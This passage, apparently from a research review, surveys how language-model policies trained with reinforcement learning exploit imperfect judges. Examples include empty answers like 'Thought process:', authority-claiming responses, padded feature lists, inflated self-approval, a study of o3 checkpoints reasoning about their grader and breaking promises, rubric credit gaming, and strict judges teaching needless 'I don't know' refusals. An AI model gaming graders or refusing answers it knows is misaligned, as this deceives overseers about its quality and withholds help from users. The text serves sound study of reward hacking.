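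Better accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee a safer reward either. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. A program compared each answer with the reference, and a judge checked only the answers that the program rejected. With an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the policy averaged 57.3 points on six benchmarks, against 55.0 with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to check answers more accurately. On answers that the program rejected, the share of the judge's approvals that were right rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that it recognised rose from 49% to 62%. Yet the policy trained with the improved judge peaked at only 55.6 points, because it had found responses that the judge accepted but GPT-4o, used as an independent check, did not.

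### Which loophole the policy exploits first

The unmodified judge in that study also accepted many empty answers when the researchers tested it directly, but the policy did not exploit them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

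exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards that the pattern earns in each step at the start of training.

One of their runs had 256 responses per step and two main patterns that the policy could exploit. In the first, the response claims authority without showing any work, as in "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." This pattern made up 2.13% of the policy's responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 accepted responses per step. In the second, the response declares the answer correct and refers vaguely to theorems. The judge accepted this pattern 90% of the time, but it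 made up only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the first pattern around step 60, although testing the judge alone would have suggested the second.

To test the idea more widely, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO, using seven different judges. All the judges saw the correct answer, and their verdicts were the only reward. The study covered 14 families of empty answers, most of them from the collection by Huang and colleagues. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured each judge's FPR by submitting a typical string from each family as the answer to 471 problems. They measured the policy's rates by sampling 4,000 responses for each set of problems. During training, a gold check hidden from the policy compared the policy's answers with the correct ones.

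The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too few to be exploited at this scale. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the empty strings at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% per family. They made three starting policies and rotated the rates among them, so a pattern that was common in one was rare in another. The judge's FPR on each pattern stayed the same, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of the pattern's frequency.

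The main experiment had 36 runs: 24 with four core judges on hard and easy problems, nine with three further judges on hard problems, and three controls without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of all outputs that showed it and were wrong but approved by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is its FPR multiplied by its production rate. That pattern had the highest FPR in six of these runs, the highest production rate in two, and neither in five.

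FPR alone was still useful for identifying which patterns the policy would exploit. Across the 24 core runs, it separated exploited patterns from the rest with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure and 0.847 for the production rate. Testing the judge therefore largely shows which patterns are dangerous, and testing the policy as well shows which of them it will exploit first. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUROC of 0.379, worse than guessing, because the judges that the policy exploited were not the less accurate ones.

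Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. Doubling it about halved the number of steps this took, and the patterns exploited first had each received between 234 and 804 rewards by then. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs. It looks as if a pattern has to receive a few hundred rewards before it is exploited, and the one that receives them fastest is exploited first.

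Lyu and colleagues then made predictions before training ten more runs. Six started from policies with only two planted patterns, which made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure correctly predicted which one would be exploited first in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might do after noticing a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of these four runs, and FPR in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had been exploited first in earlier runs, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

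The policy does not always stay with the first loophole it finds. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern later became more common than the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. This happens because GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, that average rises to the pattern's own acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepts more often still has a positive advantage. In another run, the policy had stopped producing the second pattern by then, so the first remained more common.

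Exposure also explains the puzzle about the two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the unmodified judge. For "Thought process:", the rates were 61% and 37%. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against each judge on hard problems, all three exploited the fine-tuned judge and one exploited the unmodified one.

The evidence comes from a single small policy, 300 training steps and a list of known patterns. The 12 runs with exploitation also share three starting policies. The unseeded controls showed no exploitation, but a larger policy trained by Zhao and colleagues collapsed without any planted patterns, so how often a policy produces such responses on its own needs to be measured case by case. Among newer judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost none of the other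 strings. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems.

### Why hard problems are more dangerous

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation. The core runs formed 12 pairs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

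GRPO's advantages supply part of the explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An accepted response's advantage is about 2.47 when the judge accepts one response of the eight and 0.54 when it accepts six. (Both are slightly below the 2.65 and 0.58 calculated earlier because the training software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.) An empty answer therefore pushes the policy more than four times as hard when it is the only accepted response in its group as when it is one of six. The contrast was smaller in the actual runs. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, which gives advantages of 1.7–2.0 and 0.7–0.8.

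Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other work, because rejections count against it. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of all responses, a pattern accepted 61% of the time does much better than trying to solve the problem. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 64%, the same pattern does slightly worse, and training discourages it. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a score that includes this comparison, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because the new score correctly ranked the patterns on easy problems as harmless.

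The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But the arithmetic applies to any task on which the policy seldom succeeds, and those are often the tasks developers most want it to learn.

### What happens when the true score is known exactly

In most training runs, nobody can tell how good each response really is. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can check this. A language model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the situation that decided the outcome. With only 124,416 possible situations, the program can work out exactly which features were decisive. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several flawed graders and also computed the true score of every response.

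One grader checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but ignored whether all of them were needed. Training raised the score this grader gave to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features. In one response from late in training, it listed eight when only three were decisive, and such a list passes easily because it includes the right ones. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average, about 0.20 higher than training with the flawed grader. The size of this shortfall varied when the researchers repeated the experiment under other conditions, but it appeared in all ten repetitions.

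A second grader checked only whether the response named the right decision, allow or block. It could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, yet it did less harm, leaving the true score at 0.714. Nearly every response passed, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no training signal. A judge that approves most responses but scores padded ones higher does more damage, because it teaches the model to pad.

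The third case shows that language-model judges don't always do damage. A language model read each explanation and picked out the cited features, and the program scored them. The model trained on these scores did as well as one trained on the exact score, because the judge's mistakes rarely caused a worse explanation to score higher than a better one. But the judge only had to identify the cited features, not decide whether anything was correct.

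### Wrong answers that look right

A developer can catch a policy that replies "Thought process:" by checking a few outputs or their length, but plausible wrong answers are harder to notice. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what happens when a model learns from its own verdicts on such answers. Several self-improvement proposals rely on this kind of learning because it needs no labels.

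The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then graded them without seeing the correct answers. For each question, the training data paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer of each pair more likely relative to the other and needs no separate reward model. Zhou had the model write its answers in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept accuracy low. A gold check compared the model's final answers with the correct ones but did not influence the training or the judge.

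On 1,319 test questions, averaged over three repetitions, the model approved 71.6% of its answers before training and 93.8% afterwards. Its accuracy was 20.9% before and 20.2% after.

Because the same model wrote and graded the answers, Zhou had the original model grade the trained model's answers to check whether training had only made the grader more lenient. On a sample of 128 questions, the original model's FPR rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had changed. Judges that had taken no part in the training also approved more of the wrong answers. The FPR rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Even when three judges from different families had to agree, more than half of the wrong answers were approved. These were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

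### The gap between approval and accuracy

The amount by which approval overstates accuracy follows from the earlier formula for the share of work approved, s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR. Subtracting s, the share of correct answers, gives

gap = (1 − s)·FPR − s·(1 − TPR).

This is the bias that Andrade and colleagues measured, wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections. The FPR can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, so

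gap ≤ 1 − s.

Before training, the model's accuracy was 0.209, its FPR 0.651 and its TPR 0.964, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. Two rounds of training raised it to about 0.735, close to the ceiling of about 0.80. More than two thirds of the final gap was therefore ordinary over-approval that existed before training.

Approval can't go above 100%, so a policy that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by at most 80 percentage points. This ceiling is lower for more accurate policies, which is why they are at less risk, but it doesn't determine how much a policy will actually be overrated.

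### When approval did not inflate

Zhou repeated the training, this time using the known solution instead of the judge's verdicts to pick the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. In the matching runs that used the judge's verdicts, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. Both sets of runs used the same data and algorithm, so the judge's verdicts caused the gap to widen.

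High accuracy limited the problem, as the ceiling implies. When the model could reason before answering, its starting accuracy was 76–88%, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 9–13 points. The judge was little better at rejecting wrong answers. In one of these runs it still accepted 54% of them, but there were few to accept. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model started at 89% accuracy, and approval ended about 4 points below its true accuracy.

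A stricter judge also helped. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and training on its own verdicts inflated its approval less than Qwen3-4B's.

Even with low accuracy and a lenient judge, inflation was not certain. Zhou ran the same loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed. All five runs began with approval near 65% and accuracy near 24%. Approval rose to between 81% and 86% in three runs and slipped to 60% and 64% in the other two, while accuracy hardly moved in any of them. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. Inflation was visible in response length, however. The share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40% in the inflated runs, compared with 12% and 23% in the other two.

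The main result also depends on preventing Qwen3-4B from reasoning. The model can solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason, so the judge could have found the errors, and it caught nearly all of them when it had to write its own answer first. However, low accuracy also occurs when models can reason. A smaller Qwen model that reasoned freely about recent programming problems solved about 30% of them and accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. Simply selecting the program it rated highest among 16 attempts widened the gap between how often it approved programs and how often they were correct.

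In all these experiments, the policy found the judge's mistakes by trial and error and did not need to know that a judge existed. Some models do take the judge into account. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts on tests designed to reveal such reasoning. When further training had led the later checkpoint to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, it broke a promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

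## Which judge errors spread to new tasks and which stay local

The policy that learned to answer "Thought Process:" gave that answer to thousands of questions it had never seen, so the judge's mistake had spread far beyond the responses the judge graded. But if a judge accepts a wrong date for one battle, the policy may memorise that date and change nothing else. There is also a serious argument that over-approval does little lasting harm, because training can average it out.

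### Over-approval as noise

Suppose a judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct and on nothing else about the response or the question. If each acceptance earns a reward of 1, a policy's expected reward is the share of its responses that the judge approves. For a policy that is correct with probability s, the earlier formula for that share can be rewritten as

FPR + (TPR − FPR)·s.

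As long as a judge's true positive rate (TPR) is higher than its false positive rate (FPR), a more accurate policy gets a higher average reward. If the TPR is 95% and the FPR is 60%, a policy that is right 20% of the time averages 0.67 per response, and one that is right 80% of the time averages 0.88. Both averages include a constant 0.60 from the FPR, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean. The useful part of the signal is TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J.

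Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. The average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When half the responses are correct, this gap is 2 for a perfect judge and 0.84 for the judge in the example. If p is the share of wrong responses and η the learning rate, then

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

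The sign of the right-hand side depends only on J. If J is positive, wrong responses die out, however slowly. If J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong responses, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with randomly corrupted rewards, and, as predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

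All 14 judge configurations that Andrade and colleagues tested on agent runs have a positive J. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which accepted 66% of failed runs, has a J of 0.30. If its errors were random, an agent trained on its verdicts could still learn to do the tasks properly, only more slowly.

### How much random noise training survives

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) take the optimistic view in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and, for a random share of the prompts, flipped every test result for the whole group of responses. With no results flipped, the average score on 90 other problems was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 point of this when up to 20% of groups were flipped and within about 2 points at 30%, although the margins of error allow for larger losses. It dropped substantially at 40%.

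Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at p = 20% it keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Flipping the rewards of individual responses, or individual test results, changes the ranking within the group. At a rate of 10%, this lowered scores by about 3 to 5 points, though most of these settings had one or two runs.

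Some models tolerate fewer wrong rewards than the theory predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The survey also shows that random errors with the same J can have different effects. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, runs with a J of 0.3 ended at 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and at 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

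Plesner and colleagues then used real judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with correct rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct work. These were single runs, but the decline with the smaller judge looks like the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, which random noise doesn't produce. Plesner and colleagues redrew their artificial noise each time a prompt came up, and they say it does not model persistent blind spots.

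### Learning from meaningless rewards

How much random rewards help seems to depend on the model and the benchmark. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), as Gupta and Joshi report, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

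One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. Another explanation involves clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. The dispute is unresolved, but none of these explanations involves the policy learning mathematics from the rewards.

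Shao and colleagues had also trained on answers labelled as wrong and lost little accuracy. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. After they removed these, a policy trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also corrected 62% of a sample of 600 database queries written by people. Across five models, training on the uncorrected sample gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

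Unlike random flips, these wrong labels stay the same every time the question comes up. The wrong math labels were also answers the model itself had produced, so the policy could easily earn rewards by repeating them.

### Fixed errors with and without a pattern

A persistent error need not spread to new tasks, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. One used the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs every time. The other used about 100 additional tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, and roughly half of the programs they wrongly rewarded contained real bugs. On new tasks, the policy trained with the original tests ended only 0.2 points behind the one trained with the additional tests.

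The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. All 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors were different, so the model had no obvious common trick to learn. Zhang trained small models for a short time, but two other model families gave similar results.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any response containing a certain word. Every sum was new, so memorising answers could not help the policy. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its responses with it and mostly went on to do the sums, but its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like code and make up the output, and its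 accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a trigger were initially better or worse than average. Rewarding a common trigger found in good responses tended to halt progress, while rewarding a common trigger found in bad responses caused collapse. How often the policy produced the trigger before training also mattered, as in Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure.

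A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value stalled training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the policy to miss in that direction.

Systematic rejections did less harm, because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected every response in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi conclude from studies like these that the structure of errors matters more than how often they occur. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

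### Wrong answers stay with their questions

Yue and Vance (2026) provide the most direct test of which judge errors spread, in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5, so answering beat abstaining on average only if the grader accepted more than half of the answers. Each run trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included the answer key, several judges that were about as large as the trained models and saw no reference answer, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

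When a judge rewarded wrong answers in training, the effect mostly did not spread to new questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. To check this with a grader whose errors had no pattern, Yue and Vance built one that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After a policy was trained with it, the grader accepted 83–85% of that policy's wrong answers on training questions and 35–36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

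Training with a lenient judge made Llama guess more on new questions, even though the judge's individual errors did not spread to them. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained with a lenient judge built on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key. The judge had accepted so many guesses that Llama abstained on only 1% of new questions, compared with 10% when trained with the key.

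Correct verdicts on individual answers also spread little to new questions. Yue and Vance compared trained policies with untrained ones that followed a simple rule, which was to sample 32 answers per question and abstain on the questions where those answers disagreed most. Policies trained with the answer key or with Sonnet as the grader were about as good as this rule at choosing which new questions to answer. The information from those graders added about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

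### Style spreads

The form of an answer doesn't depend on the question, so a policy can reuse it anywhere. When a grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, policies also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Reusing a form can help, as when a judge built on OLMo-2 led Llama to answer in full sentences on one dataset and about a third of Llama's previously wrong answers became correct. But in one run without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, a smaller policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

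OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread in a commercial product. After the release of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI found that "Nerdy", an optional personality, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It had trained this personality with a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, that signal gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without either word.

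OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many of these words in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which models learn a habit from earlier models' outputs. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model still mentioned the creatures more often, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

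### Twelve verdicts about capitals

Because lenient judges taught the policies to guess, Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and they raised the threshold for acceptance until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Any grader this strict must reject good work. If a share ρ of the answers is correct and the grader accepts a share A of all answers, it rejects at least

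1 − A/ρ

of the correct ones. About 83% of Llama's answers on one dataset, PopQA, were correct, so a grader that accepted 35% had to reject at least 58% of the correct ones. Judges differ in *which* correct answers they reject.

The judges rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states far more often than those about present-day ones. The Qwen judge gave a 96% probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because its threshold was 98%. The 750 training questions included twelve about former states that Llama answered correctly, and the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers.

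Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones that had not appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187. With three other strict judges, the figure was 89–94%. Llama refused at most 6% of the present-day capitals. When random rejections led to the same amount of abstention overall, it lost about half of the former-state capitals, so strictness explains only part of the loss.

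To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the rest, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a much milder threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then varied only its verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them all. Each figure is the average of three runs, and refusals were far higher in every run where the grader rejected the twelve than in any run where it accepted them. With a strict grader copied from another judge, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

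The policies applied the judge's tendency more consistently than the judge did. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Llama could still name the capitals, however. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 95% of the questions it had refused.

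Ordinary monitoring would miss this loss. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. The strict judges changed which questions the policies refused without increasing the total. The same problem affected questions of the form "In what country is X?" Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of those they had reliably answered before, compared with 42% for random rejections and 3% for the answer key.

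A milder threshold reduced the damage but didn't reliably prevent it. With four judges that each accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 42% and 38% of the questions about former-state capitals after training with two of them, and 3% and 7% after training with the other two. Individual runs with the first two judges ranged from 10% to 68%.

### Five judges with the same blind spot

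A majority vote of five judges, which should cancel out individual mistakes, separated right from wrong on Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.82–0.87 for the single judges. But when the vote was as strict as the single judges, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. The trained policies then refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the unseen former-state capitals they had known.

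The vote failed because the judges rejected many of the same correct answers, even though they came from different developers. When one of four judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train with one.

Graders with more knowledge avoided the problem. The policies refused no questions about capitals when the judge was Sonnet, or when the Qwen judge had a reference answer and used its normal threshold. Yue and Vance also got good results from a grader with no outside knowledge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 agreed, and otherwise only "I don't know". Across six combinations of policy and dataset, this scored on average within 0.2 points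 of the answer key on a 100-point scale, and the policies refused only 9–11% of the questions about capitals. It did worse where the policy was overconfident, so setting the cut-off still requires some labelled questions.

An answer key can also cause refusals. On one dataset, grading against the key marked 37–39% of correct answers wrong because their wording didn't match. These errors occurred on all kinds of questions, and Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question.

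### What a policy can recognise

For several kinds of error, Yue and Vance divided the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions. The result is the share of the effect that spreads:

| The grader's error | Share that spreads |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejects correct answers to an arbitrary half of the questions of every type | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges tend to reject | 9% |
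| Rejects the correct answers that a particular strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers, including those that other judges also accept | 26% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

An error spreads to new tasks if the policy can recognise, from the question or the form of its own answer, when the error applies. For example, a policy can tell that a question is about a former state or that its answer is long. But if the judge accepts wrong answers from an arbitrary list, the policy can't tell which ones it would accept for a question the policy has never seen. The earlier experiments also fit this explanation. "Thought Process:" works as a response to any question, while a buggy program that passes three weak tests earns no reward on another task.

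How far an error spreads also depends on the rewards given in similar cases. Llama kept answering questions about present-day capitals because the judges accepted most of those answers in training. When Yue and Vance distributed the same number of rejections across both kinds of capital, the model refused 95% of questions about the capitals of former states and 60% of those about present-day ones. OpenAI's Nerdy reward, by contrast, applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it did nothing to discourage goblins elsewhere, which may be why they spread.

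The finding that wrong answers stay local comes from experiments on short factual questions and depends on the penalty for drifting from the original model. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%. It is unknown whether judges create similar blind spots in open-ended work. Yue and Vance looked for them in judges' verdicts on harmless requests, but the rejections were not concentrated in particular categories.

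Developers can look for such patterns before training by having the judge grade answers the policy gives consistently, then counting the rejections for each kind of question. For Llama with the strictest judges, these counts had a rank correlation of 0.65 with later refusals across ten kinds of question. At the least strict of the raised thresholds, the correlation was 0.14 because there were too few refusals to rank.

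## Rubric rewards and how they are gamed

Most of the judges discussed so far give a single verdict on a whole response. For open-ended requests, such as medical questions, developers often supply a rubric for each prompt and reward the policy for the criteria its response meets. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace this approach to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model gives feedback based on written principles.

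### From criteria to a reward

The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Criteria for things the response should do have positive weights, and criteria for things it should avoid have negative ones. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, a common formula is

reward = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|,

where Σ₊ covers the positive criteria, Σ₋ the negative ones and Σ all of them. A response that does everything the rubric asks and avoids everything it penalises gets a reward of 1.

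Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. Response A gives general advice and ends with "see a doctor if you are worried". The judge wrongly accepts this as meeting the first criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Judge's mark for A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs medical care the same day | 5 | Not met | **Met** | Met |
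| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Lists the signs of dehydration | 2 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Recommends aspirin, which is unsafe for children | −1 | Not met | Not met | Not met |

With correct marks, A would get (0 + 2 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.5 and B would get 0.8. The one mistake raises A's reward to 1.0, so if both responses are in the same GRPO group, training shifts the policy toward A, which leaves out the urgent advice.

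Researchers expected rubrics to be harder to game than a single overall score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that judges giving one score tend to favour length and style. A rubric has narrower questions, and Shan and Shao add that developers can see which criteria earned the reward and control what counts. Early results were encouraging. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier project in which rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% over rewards based on rating scales on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

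### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) examined what training does to such a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

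On the original model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly lenient. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of all criteria and wrongly refused credit for 4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

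exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the new credits have a total weight of 200 and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 80, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits shows what the policy is currently learning, and requiring a unanimous panel keeps the estimate low.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When the researchers trained larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

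Part of this rise may reflect slower progress. Once a policy has few criteria left that it can learn to meet, the judge's ordinary errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But the medical policy's score on HealthBench also fell. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weaker judge therefore still improved the policy, although training for longer made it worse. Each setting was run only once.

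The two judges differed less on ordinary responses. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both medicine and science, as high as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

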